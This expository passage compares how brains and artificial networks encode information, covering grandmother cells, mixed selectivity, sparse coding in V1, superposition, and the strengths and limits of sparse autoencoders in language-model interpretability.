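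Pooling 1,425 recordings narrowed the most likely range of *a* to between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a cell would respond to 50 to 150 things, and each thing would activate about 5 million cells. Waydo and colleagues regard these numbers as upper limits because electrodes miss silent cells. Their calculation also assumes that all cells are equally selective, which seems doubtful. It predicted responses in about 16 recordings in a typical session, but the real sessions averaged 8, with responses to nearly as many pictures as predicted for 16.

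Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, describes a bias in the other direction. A true grandmother cell would fire only at its background rate until the experimenter happened to show the right grandmother. Experimenters usually move on from a cell that responds to nothing, so they are unlikely to find a grandmother cell, and they couldn't prove what it was if they did. Barwich (2019) treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea that was still useful, because its failure made researchers look at the problem differently.

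### Reading a population

The alternative is a population code, in which the pattern of activity across many cells identifies what the animal sees. For example, a V1 cell that prefers vertical lines might fire 20 spikes per second both for a faint vertical line and for a bright line tilted by 20 degrees, so its firing rate alone can't distinguish them. A neighbour that prefers a tilt of 40 degrees might fire 5 spikes per second for the first line and 20 for the second, so the two cells together reveal which line is present.

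Some properties exist only across a population of cells. According to the textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation*, more V1 cells prefer vertical and horizontal edges than slanted ones. This matches how common those edges are in natural images, and people are better at judging orientations close to vertical or horizontal.

Földiák classifies codes by the fraction of cells that are active at once. The table combines his comparison with the number of patterns that 100 on-or-off cells can form.

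| | One cell per thing | Sparse code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cells out of 100 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Possible patterns | 100 | About 75 million | About 10²⁹ |
| Speed of learning a response | Very fast | Fast | Slow |
| Generalisation to new things | None | Good | Good |
| Interference between memories | None | Controlled | Strong |
| Things represented at once | Unlimited | Several | One |

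If each thing has its own cell, an animal can learn to run from a snake by strengthening a single connection. But a slightly different snake might activate a different cell that has no learned connection. In a dense code, each thing shares many cells with every other, so learning about one disturbs what the animal has learned about the rest.

Overlap also limits how many things a population can represent at once. If a cat activates cells 1 and 2 and a dog activates cells 3 and 4, a cat and a dog together activate all four. Two other animals, one activating cells 1 and 3 and the other activating cells 2 and 4, would produce the same result, so the set of active cells doesn't show which pair is present.

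Földiák argues that the cortex uses sparse codes as a compromise, but their sparseness seems to vary between brain regions. Waydo and colleagues cite a study in which cells in the monkey superior temporal sulcus responded to about a third of the stimuli, compared with under 1% for cells in the human medial temporal lobe. Collins and Jin (2006) argue in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that even a grandmother-cell code can be efficient if other cells represent the input in a distributed way.

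### Why a combination needs its own cell

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of what an animal sees, remembers and is about to do. A population code doesn't require such mixing, since each cell could still signal a single property, such as orientation or colour. But Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note in *Why neurons mix* that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

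Neuroscientists say that a cell that responds to many different things has mixed selectivity. They are most interested in cells whose response to a combination of variables can't be predicted from their responses to each variable alone.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (Kira, Safaai and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality maze for mice that shows why such cells are useful. A mouse runs down a corridor with black or white walls, then past a neutral stretch to a junction with one black side and one white side. It gets a reward for turning towards the colour it saw first. The mouse has to combine the remembered colour with the layout of the junction, because neither alone determines the correct turn. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" because the mouse should turn right if the first walls were black or the junction has black on the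 left, but not both.

Let cell 1 fire (1) if the first walls were black, and cell 2 fire (1) if black is on the left at the junction. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the cells' activity with a threshold θ. To signal "turn right" correctly, it would need

*w*₁ > θ (only cell 1 fires, so turn right)

*w*₂ > θ (only cell 2 fires, so turn right)

0 ≤ θ (neither fires, so turn left)

*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ (both fire, so turn left)

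The first two lines imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, which contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

A third cell that signals the product of the other two, and so fires only when both do, solves the problem:

| First walls | Black side at junction | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 1 + cell 2 − 2 × cell 3 | Correct turn |
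|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Black | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| White | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Black | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |

With a threshold of one half, the readout is right every time. A third cell that only added the responses of the other two would not help, because the readout can already add them.

Fusi and colleagues explain this geometrically. If each cell's firing rate is a coordinate, the four situations are four points. With only cells 1 and 2, the points are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Adding cell 3 moves one corner out of the square's plane, so a flat surface can separate any group of points from the rest. There are 16 ways to assign left and right turns to the four situations. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the first two cells and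 all 16 from the three cells together.

Two variables with *k* values each have *k*² combinations, but cells that each signal only one variable give at most 2*k* − 1 dimensions, counting one for the threshold. For ten colours and ten shapes, this is 19 dimensions for 100 combinations, and the gap widens quickly as *k* increases. The number of different responses a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

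### Mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested these ideas in 2013, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both the objects and their order. In one task, it then saw a second sequence and had to indicate whether it matched the first. In the other, it saw several objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

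Many cells responded to combinations of these variables. To find out how much the mixing mattered, the researchers altered the recordings so that no cell's average response differed between the two tasks. They could still tell from the cells' combined activity which task the monkey was doing. If a cell fires for a cup in the matching task and for a ball in the looking task, its average response can be the same in both, but its response reveals the task when combined with that of another cell that signals which object is present. Hu and colleagues cite this result as a warning that someone who looks only for selective cells can miss how a system is organised.

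The researchers also estimated how many dimensions the activity occupied. There are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and they calculated the number of dimensions from the share of these that a linear readout could reproduce. They tested each readout on trials they had not used to fit it, because random variation between trials would otherwise look like extra dimensions. When the monkeys performed correctly, the number of dimensions was about as high as the task allowed.

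The cells' responses were less mixed before the monkey made a mistake. The recordings still showed which two objects the monkey had seen, so it had apparently not failed to see or remember them. Fusi and colleagues take this as evidence that correct behaviour depends on mixed cells. The result fits their theory well, but it's a correlation. A lapse of attention might have reduced the mixing and separately caused the mistake.

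Researchers disagree about whether mixed cells come in types. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a continuous spectrum in which each cell weights the variables differently. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish such populations from those whose cells fall into groups. The answer matters because a few groups would be much easier to describe than thousands of unique cells.

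### What mixing costs

A code that separates every combination of features makes it harder to apply learning to new cases. For example, one cell might respond to red squares, another to green squares, a third to red circles and a fourth to green circles. A linear readout of these cells can produce any response to any combination. But if an animal learns to tell red from green using only squares, it strengthens connections from the first two cells, and neither of them fires for a circle. If one cell signaled red whatever the shape, what the animal learned from squares would also apply to circles.

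Fusi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They write that when a task depends on only one variable, the best code represents just that variable. To judge which ear hears the louder sound, for instance, the brain needs only the difference between the two sounds. Keeping other information makes the readout more likely to learn accidental features of the examples.

*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that, in the motor system, cortical activity before a movement occupied more dimensions under high-frequency stimulation, and a linear readout generalised less well. The researchers illustrate why with responses arranged in a ring. A line that separates top from bottom on the left side of a flat ring also works on the right side, but it may not if the ring bends out of the plane.

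Brains seem to deal with the conflict partly by changing the code over time. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys decided whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal activity first mixed several kinds of information, such as the numbers and their order. It then became a simpler code for "same" or "different". A readout of this code also worked for pairs of numbers it had not been fitted to. Some cells signalled only a number or only the decision, while others combined the two.

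The same group of cells may be able to support both generalisation and many distinctions. In the maze example, adding cell 3 doesn't stop cell 1 from signalling the first colour in every situation. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2020 that activity in monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex generalised to new conditions while allowing a linear readout to make many distinctions. Artificial networks trained on several tasks also develop representations suited to generalisation, according to *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*.

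The role of cells that add two variables is less clear. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* links them to generalisation, but *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* says experimenters have found very few.

### Mixed signals in the visual cortex

Most of this evidence comes from areas far from the eyes, but visual areas also combine what an animal sees with other information. Fusi and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys searched for a target picture in a sequence of pictures. Recognising the target requires comparing the picture on the screen with the one in memory, much like the comparison in the maze. IT and the perirhinal cortex, which receives signals from IT, contained similar amounts of information about the task, but a linear readout could extract more of that information from the perirhinal cortex.

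Kira and colleagues found cells that combined the remembered colour with the current view even in mouse V1. These cells were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory. They appeared as the mice learned the task, which took two to four months. As a population, they were more informative before correct turns than before wrong ones.

In some sessions, the mice ran differently on the treadmill after seeing black walls than after seeing white ones. The first colour predicted their choices better than their running did, so they probably weren't using their running to remember the colour. But the difference in running could still have changed the cells' activity, because movement strongly affects V1 cells in mice. In 2010 Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that running more than doubled many cells' responses to striped patterns, without changing which orientation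 the cells preferred.

In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 cells at once in the visual cortex of mice while filming the animals' faces. Whisking, sniffing and other small facial movements also predicted a substantial part of the cells' activity, even when there was nothing to see. This activity continued when the mice saw pictures. The pictures added responses along other directions in the space of firing rates, so a linear readout could recover the picture and ignore the movement. Some of the activity that a model of mouse V1 treats as noise therefore reflects movements of the mouse's face and body.

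Movement has less direct effect on V1 in monkeys than in mice. Bharath Talluri, Hendrikje Nienborg and colleagues filmed macaques' faces and bodies while recording from V1 and neighbouring areas. They reported in 2023 that activity varied with the animals' movements, but mostly because movements, especially of the eyes, changed the image on the retina. Once they accounted for that, little effect of movement remained. The movement signals in mouse V1 are well established, but they are a poor guide to V1 in monkeys, and probably in people.

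### Are polysemantic units the same thing?

Interpretability researchers call an artificial unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Researchers can't tell what stimulus is present from the activation of one polysemantic unit or the firing rate of one mixed cell. They have to look at other units or cells as well, which led researchers in both fields to study populations. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between single units and populations as a hypothesis. After finding a selective unit, a researcher should check whether the wider population is also involved in the computation. If the finding is a pattern across a population, the researcher should check whether a few units are enough to explain the behaviour.

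But the usual explanations for the mixing differ. A mouse in the maze needs to know both which colour came first and how the junction looks, so a cell that responds to the combination is useful. Recognising cats and cars doesn't require a signal for "cat or car". The usual explanation for a unit that responds to both is superposition, meaning that the network has more features to represent than units, so some features share a unit, which does little harm if they rarely appear together. If so, a network with more units might represent cats and cars separately, whereas the mouse would need to combine memory and sight however many cells it had.

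The response to both things together also helps to distinguish the two. Let *cat* and *car* be 1 when the thing is present and 0 when it isn't, and compare two units:

max(0, 3 *cat* + 3 *car*)

max(0, 3 *cat* + 3 *car* − 4)

Two units have identical weights and differ only in the constant. The first has an activation of 3 for a cat, 3 for a car and 6 for both. The second has an activation of 0 for either one alone and 2 for both, so it detects the combination. Neuroscientists who study mixed selectivity routinely test every combination of their variables, but a list of the images that activate a unit most may not include any image of a cat next to a car.

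In brains, too, it isn't always clear whether a mixed cell reflects a useful combination or crowding. Fusi and colleagues note that random connections are a very efficient way to produce mixed cells, and that part of the fruit fly's system for smell seems to be wired this way. A cell with random inputs responds to an arbitrary combination, which may never be useful. *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing* describes a network model in which the share of mixed cells doubled, and cells dedicated to one kind of signal became rarer, when the stimuli to be learned had more dimensions.

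A cell may also respond to things that seem unrelated only because the observer has missed the connection. When the researchers tested the Jennifer Aniston cell again the next day, it responded to Lisa Kudrow as well. Someone who had never seen *Friends*, the television series they both starred in, might have concluded that the cell responded to two unrelated people.

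## Can mixed responses be separated into simple features?

If a network stores "cat" and "car" in one unit only because it has too few units, the two features may still be separate in the pattern of activity across many units. To find them, researchers need a method that doesn't require guessing the features in advance. The method interpretability researchers have used most began in the 1990s as a theory of V1.

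### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why simple cells have small, striped receptive fields. They wrote each image as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary:

*Î* = *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*φ*ₙ

The *φ*s are the patterns, which are the same for every image. The coefficients, the *a*s, give the amount of each pattern in one particular image. Olshausen and Field guessed that any natural image needs only a few patterns out of a large set, so they looked for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise

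cost = Σ (*I* − *Î*)² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the image *I* and its reconstruction *Î*, pixel by pixel. The second term penalizes using many patterns at once. *S* can be, for example, the absolute value of the coefficient *a* or log(1 + *a*²), and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a two-pixel image has values (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The coefficients 3, 4 and 0 reproduce the image exactly, and so do 0, 0 and 5. The absolute-value penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so the second is better. Three independent linear filters would respond to this image with 3, 4 and 5, but in sparse coding overlapping patterns compete to account for the image, and here only one stays active.

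Nobody has to supply the dictionary, because the algorithm learns it:

1. Fill the dictionary with random patterns.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and, for each image, search for the coefficients that minimise the cost.
3. Keep the coefficients fixed and change each pattern slightly, by a small multiple of the average of *a*ᵢ(*I* − *Î*). This moves the pattern towards whatever the reconstructions that used it had missed.
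4. Rescale the patterns so that every coefficient keeps the same variance. Without this step, the algorithm could lower the penalty just by making the patterns larger and the coefficients smaller.
5. Return to step 2 with new images.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. They then trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, its dictionary of 192 patterns had stabilized. Almost all the patterns were small striped patches that differed in position, orientation and stripe width, and together they covered the full range of all three.

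Principal component analysis, an older method, finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture the most variance. When Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images, most of the patterns spread across the whole image patch and looked nothing like the receptive fields of cortical cells.

### How well the theory fits V1

The learned patterns resemble simple cells' receptive fields but are a little stubbier, averaging 1.3 times as long as they are wide, compared with about 2 for real cells. Olshausen and Field thought that several other algorithms built on similar principles could produce much the same patterns. The resemblance is therefore better evidence that V1's filters suit natural images than that V1 uses this algorithm.

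They said they had not explained why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement, or how complex cells and later visual areas work. Later researchers have extended the theory somewhat. According to *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model explains the fraction*, a study of why the cortex has its particular mixture of excitatory and inhibitory cells, sparse coding can also account for how light outside the classical receptive field affects V1 cells. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) considered what happens when there are more patterns than image dimensions. The patterns must then overlap, and the competition between them makes the responses nonlinear.

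The theory also predicts that only a small fraction of V1 cells are active for any one image. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports a direct test in awake macaques, using calcium imaging. On average, about 0.5% of the recorded cells responded to a given natural image at more than half their maximum, which is even sparser than single-electrode estimates. But calcium imaging can miss weak responses, and the recordings came only from the upper layer. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that other studies of the cortex have found dense activity, or a mixture of dense and sparse.

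A low percentage of active cells can also be misleading. If the same 5 cells out of 100 respond to every image, the activity looks sparse but doesn't distinguish one image from another. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) examined recordings from several areas of macaque cortex, including V1, and found that responses to different stimuli were highly correlated in every data set. Some of the apparent sparseness may come from the same few cells responding to different images.

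### Superposition

Sparse coding describes images, but the same mathematics can describe the activations inside an artificial network. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small artificial networks to study how superposition could work. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. With two units there is room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share the space if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

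*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

(Activations can be negative in some parts of a network.) To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of *f*₁ | Reading of *f*₂ | Reading of *f*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
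| *f*₂ | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *f*₃ | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit stands for a single feature, but the readings are exact when only one feature is present. With two present, each reading drops to half its proper value, and with all three, the activations cancel. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more will coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors.

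### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations *x* from the network under study and computes

*z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The first line, the encoder, produces a long list of numbers *z*, one for each learned feature. The second, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the activations. Each column of *D* is the direction of one learned feature, so *D* is the dictionary. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

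‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

This is almost the same objective as in sparse coding, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, treats the two methods as sharing one mathematical template. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each input, while the encoder produces them in a single step, which makes it practical to process hundreds of millions of words.

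The single step makes the encoder less accurate than a search. In the three-feature example, when *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both present at strength 1, a search restricted to non-negative coefficients returns values very close to the correct 1, 1 and 0. No encoder of the form above can be correct for every feature alone and for every pair. For its first output to be 1 for *f*₁ alone, for *f*₁ with *f*₂ and for *f*₁ with *f*₃, its weights would have to be orthogonal to both *f*₂ and *f*₃. But those two directions span the whole space, so the weights would all be zero and the output would be 1 for every input, even those without *f*₁.

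In 2023, a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken and another group that included Hoagy Cunningham applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. They found features that people could easily name, such as features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. The next year, researchers trained much larger autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Some hoped the method would eventually produce a complete list of the concepts inside a model.

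### What sparse autoencoders miss

The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to reconstruct 2,304 activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, from 73,728 learned features. One of the better autoencoders explained 85% of the variance. The remaining 15% is activity that the learned features fail to describe, since none of it is noise.

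The penalty can also merge features that should be separate. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and always appear together at strength 1. With one dictionary entry for each feature, the penalty is 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

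A milder version of this happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building "starts with S" into its entry for "short". The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on that word, and a researcher who relies on it will wrongly conclude that the word doesn't start with S. David Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature may also split into several narrow ones, so the number of concepts that researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

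The features also depend on chance. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that when they retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start, only about 30% of its features reappeared. Each run's list of features could still be useful, but it can't be the definitive list of the model's concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each example. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as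 is probably true of real networks, this type recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones.

A second test, on Gemma, limited how much an autoencoder could learn. Each dictionary direction started out random and had to stay close to its starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

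| Measure | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are less damning than they look, because a direction at the limit still has 36% of its squared length free to adapt. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training therefore makes a difference, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much of that difference comes from finding real features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores even for networks that have never been trained.

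Olshausen and Field faced a small version of this problem in 1996. Their coefficients were fairly sparse even when the dictionary was still random, because the search for coefficients favors sparse ones. Training raised their measure of sparseness from 7 to 20. A sparse code was therefore not enough to show that the dictionary was good, but they could also check it using the artificial images and the receptive fields of real cells. Language model researchers have nothing comparable to real cells to check a dictionary against.

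### Google DeepMind's decision and the replies

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that they would put less work into sparse autoencoders. They had tested whether the method helped with a practical task, recognising prompts with a harmful purpose. Some prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safety training), and some harmless prompts looked harmful. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks absent from training.

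A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, so the reconstruction had probably lost some of the relevant information.

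Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were having similar trouble. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on an individual dataset, but that adding them to a set of other methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's group still thought a future version of the autoencoders might be useful.

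It's unclear what the harmful-intent test shows about autoencoders. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find, and the probe may have succeeded by combining many smaller clues. In an online exchange about the announcement, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test, he thought, would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by choosing which ones a classifier may rely on.

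Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They reduced the bias by removing the features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task had been easier than it looked. A DeepMind researcher replied that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

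The two sides agreed more than this suggests. Another participant compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups that may or may not correspond to anything real, and Marks largely agreed. He thought approximate interpretability could already be useful, and that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had the most reason to change their minds.

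Smith and colleagues themselves used an autoencoder to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They had to correct this before running a fair test. Simpler methods may work as well even for finding such differences.

Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had since moved further away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that bear on safety and can be tested on current models, and it prefers the simplest method that works. Other researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, researchers used one to find features, then tested those features by suppressing them. The method has worked better as a source of ideas to test in this way than as an inventory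 of concepts.

### Applying the method to brains

Neuroscientists have also begun to use sparse autoencoders on recordings from animals. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a version that his group at Harvard and collaborators developed before the method became popular for language models. It treats a cell's activity as a sum of a few short response shapes, which can occur at different times and strengths. Dopamine cells, for example, respond to both how valuable and how noticeable an event is, and the method separated the two parts of the response even on single trials. Ba asks whether such components are the true ones, and notes that a person still has to label them.

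*A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* presents software for the same purpose. The software recovered the right features from synthetic data. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes an autoencoder inside a network that decodes recordings from mouse visual cortex. The decoder kept its accuracy, and some of the learned features were selective. A related method, sparse component analysis, looks for an accurate, sparse description of a whole population of neurons. Andrew Zimnik and colleagues introduced it as a way to separate the computations that one population carries out. Musacchio (2026) discusses their paper in *Sparse component analysis*.

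Features from a language model can also help describe brain activity. Lepori and two co-authors (2026) used them to predict functional MRI responses in the language areas of eight people. Earlier studies had used a model's raw activations, but critics objected that this compared one black box with another. With named features, researchers can at least say which properties of a sentence the prediction depends on.

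*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common theory of superposition for brains and artificial networks, but the two are studied under very different conditions. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million pieces of text with every activation available and no noise, whereas an experimenter has noisy recordings from a small fraction of an animal's cells. If recovery is poor in artificial networks, there is little reason to expect better in brains, unless brains are simpler to decompose.

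### Were single units the right place after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single units were too mixed to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers gave up on single units too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could support a given behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. In one task, the model had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They replaced the activation of each unit outside the set with its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

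About 200 units were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour being studied, which is as few as with features from a sparse autoencoder. In each layer, a fixed function acts on every unit separately, and then weights mix the results. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers had mostly looked at the values after mixing. Arora and colleagues found that using the values before mixing made the sets of units about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence removed the autoencoders' remaining advantage.

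They also examined how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential units, they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. On a set of 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" unit usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

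But choosing 23 units out of 257 for their clear descriptions makes the circuit look simpler than it is. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. A unit with a clear role in one task can also have quite different roles in others.

### Why features might line up with cells

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a reason why single cells might be easier to interpret than the theory of superposition suggests. Cells can't fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy, so giving each variable its own cell can use less energy than mixing variables within cells.

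Suppose two cells represent two variables, *u* and *v*, which range independently from −1 to 1 and average zero. If each cell represents one variable, the firing rates can be *u* + 1 and *v* + 1, where the added 1 keeps them from going negative. The two rates then add up to 2 on average. If the cells instead mix the variables, as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2, the lowest possible value is −√2, so √2 must be added to each rate. The average total rises to 2.83, which is 41% more firing for the same information.

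The result depends on how the variables occur together. If *u* and *v* are never both extreme, so that |*u*| + |*v*| never exceeds 1, the mixed cells need a constant of only 0.71 each. They then fire 1.41 in total, while the separate cells still fire 2, so mixing uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell say that variables should separate only when their combinations nearly fill a square. They acknowledge that most of their evidence concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers understand the task better than they do in vision. Even in prefrontal cortex, many cells have mixed selectivity, so saving energy can't be the only influence.

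Many artificial networks also have units whose outputs can't be negative, and training often penalizes large weights, so the argument may apply to them. If it does, it would help explain why Arora and colleagues found such small circuits when they looked at the numbers directly after the fixed function.

### From units to subspaces

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) examines whether a network can keep two functions separate even when every unit takes part in both. The researchers trained networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. In one, the network had to point away from a stimulus, and in another, report which of two stimuli was stronger. They then looked for one part of the activity that only the first task needed and another that only the second needed.

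They looked for these parts in three ways. The strictest was to sort the units into groups. The next was to rotate the space of activations before grouping, which helps if the functions lie along perpendicular directions that don't match the units. For example, if one unit carries (*A* + *B*)/√2 and another carries (*A* − *B*)/√2, removing either unit damages both functions, but rotating by 45 degrees separates *A* from *B*. The most flexible was a general linear map, which can also stretch and slant the space, so it can separate directions that aren't perpendicular.

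For each method, Saha and colleagues removed one part at a time while the network was running and measured the drop in accuracy on each task. Their score requires a double dissociation, in which each removal impairs one task and spares the other:

score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

A negative result counts as 0. Suppose removing the first part lowers performance on its own task by 60 percentage points and on the other task by 10, while removing the second part lowers performance on its own task by 50 and on the other by 5. The score is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

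| How the activity is divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two kinds of network differ in the fixed function that each unit applies. Softplus gives only positive numbers, and tanh gives numbers between −1 and 1. We would expect the difference in the first row if non-negative activity helps functions line up with units, although Saha and colleagues did not test the effect of energy costs. Someone who lesioned only groups of units in the tanh network would have concluded that the two tasks shared all their mechanisms.

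A flexible enough map might create a separation that isn't really there, so they ran several controls. For two tasks that share computations, such as comparing stimuli with and without a delay, even the best general map scored no more than about 0.05. In other networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, compared with 0.26 for the learned ones. The 0.47 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result across the settings they tried, but the scores for the tasks that failed to separate were selected the same way.

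They found a similar pattern in a large image-recognition network, where they tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style. Sorting the units hardly worked, a rotation worked moderately well and a general map worked best. Here they checked only whether each part could retrieve pictures with the same content or style, and did not remove either part to see what the network could no longer do. The style part better predicted functional MRI responses in people's V1 and V2, while the content part better predicted responses in higher visual areas.

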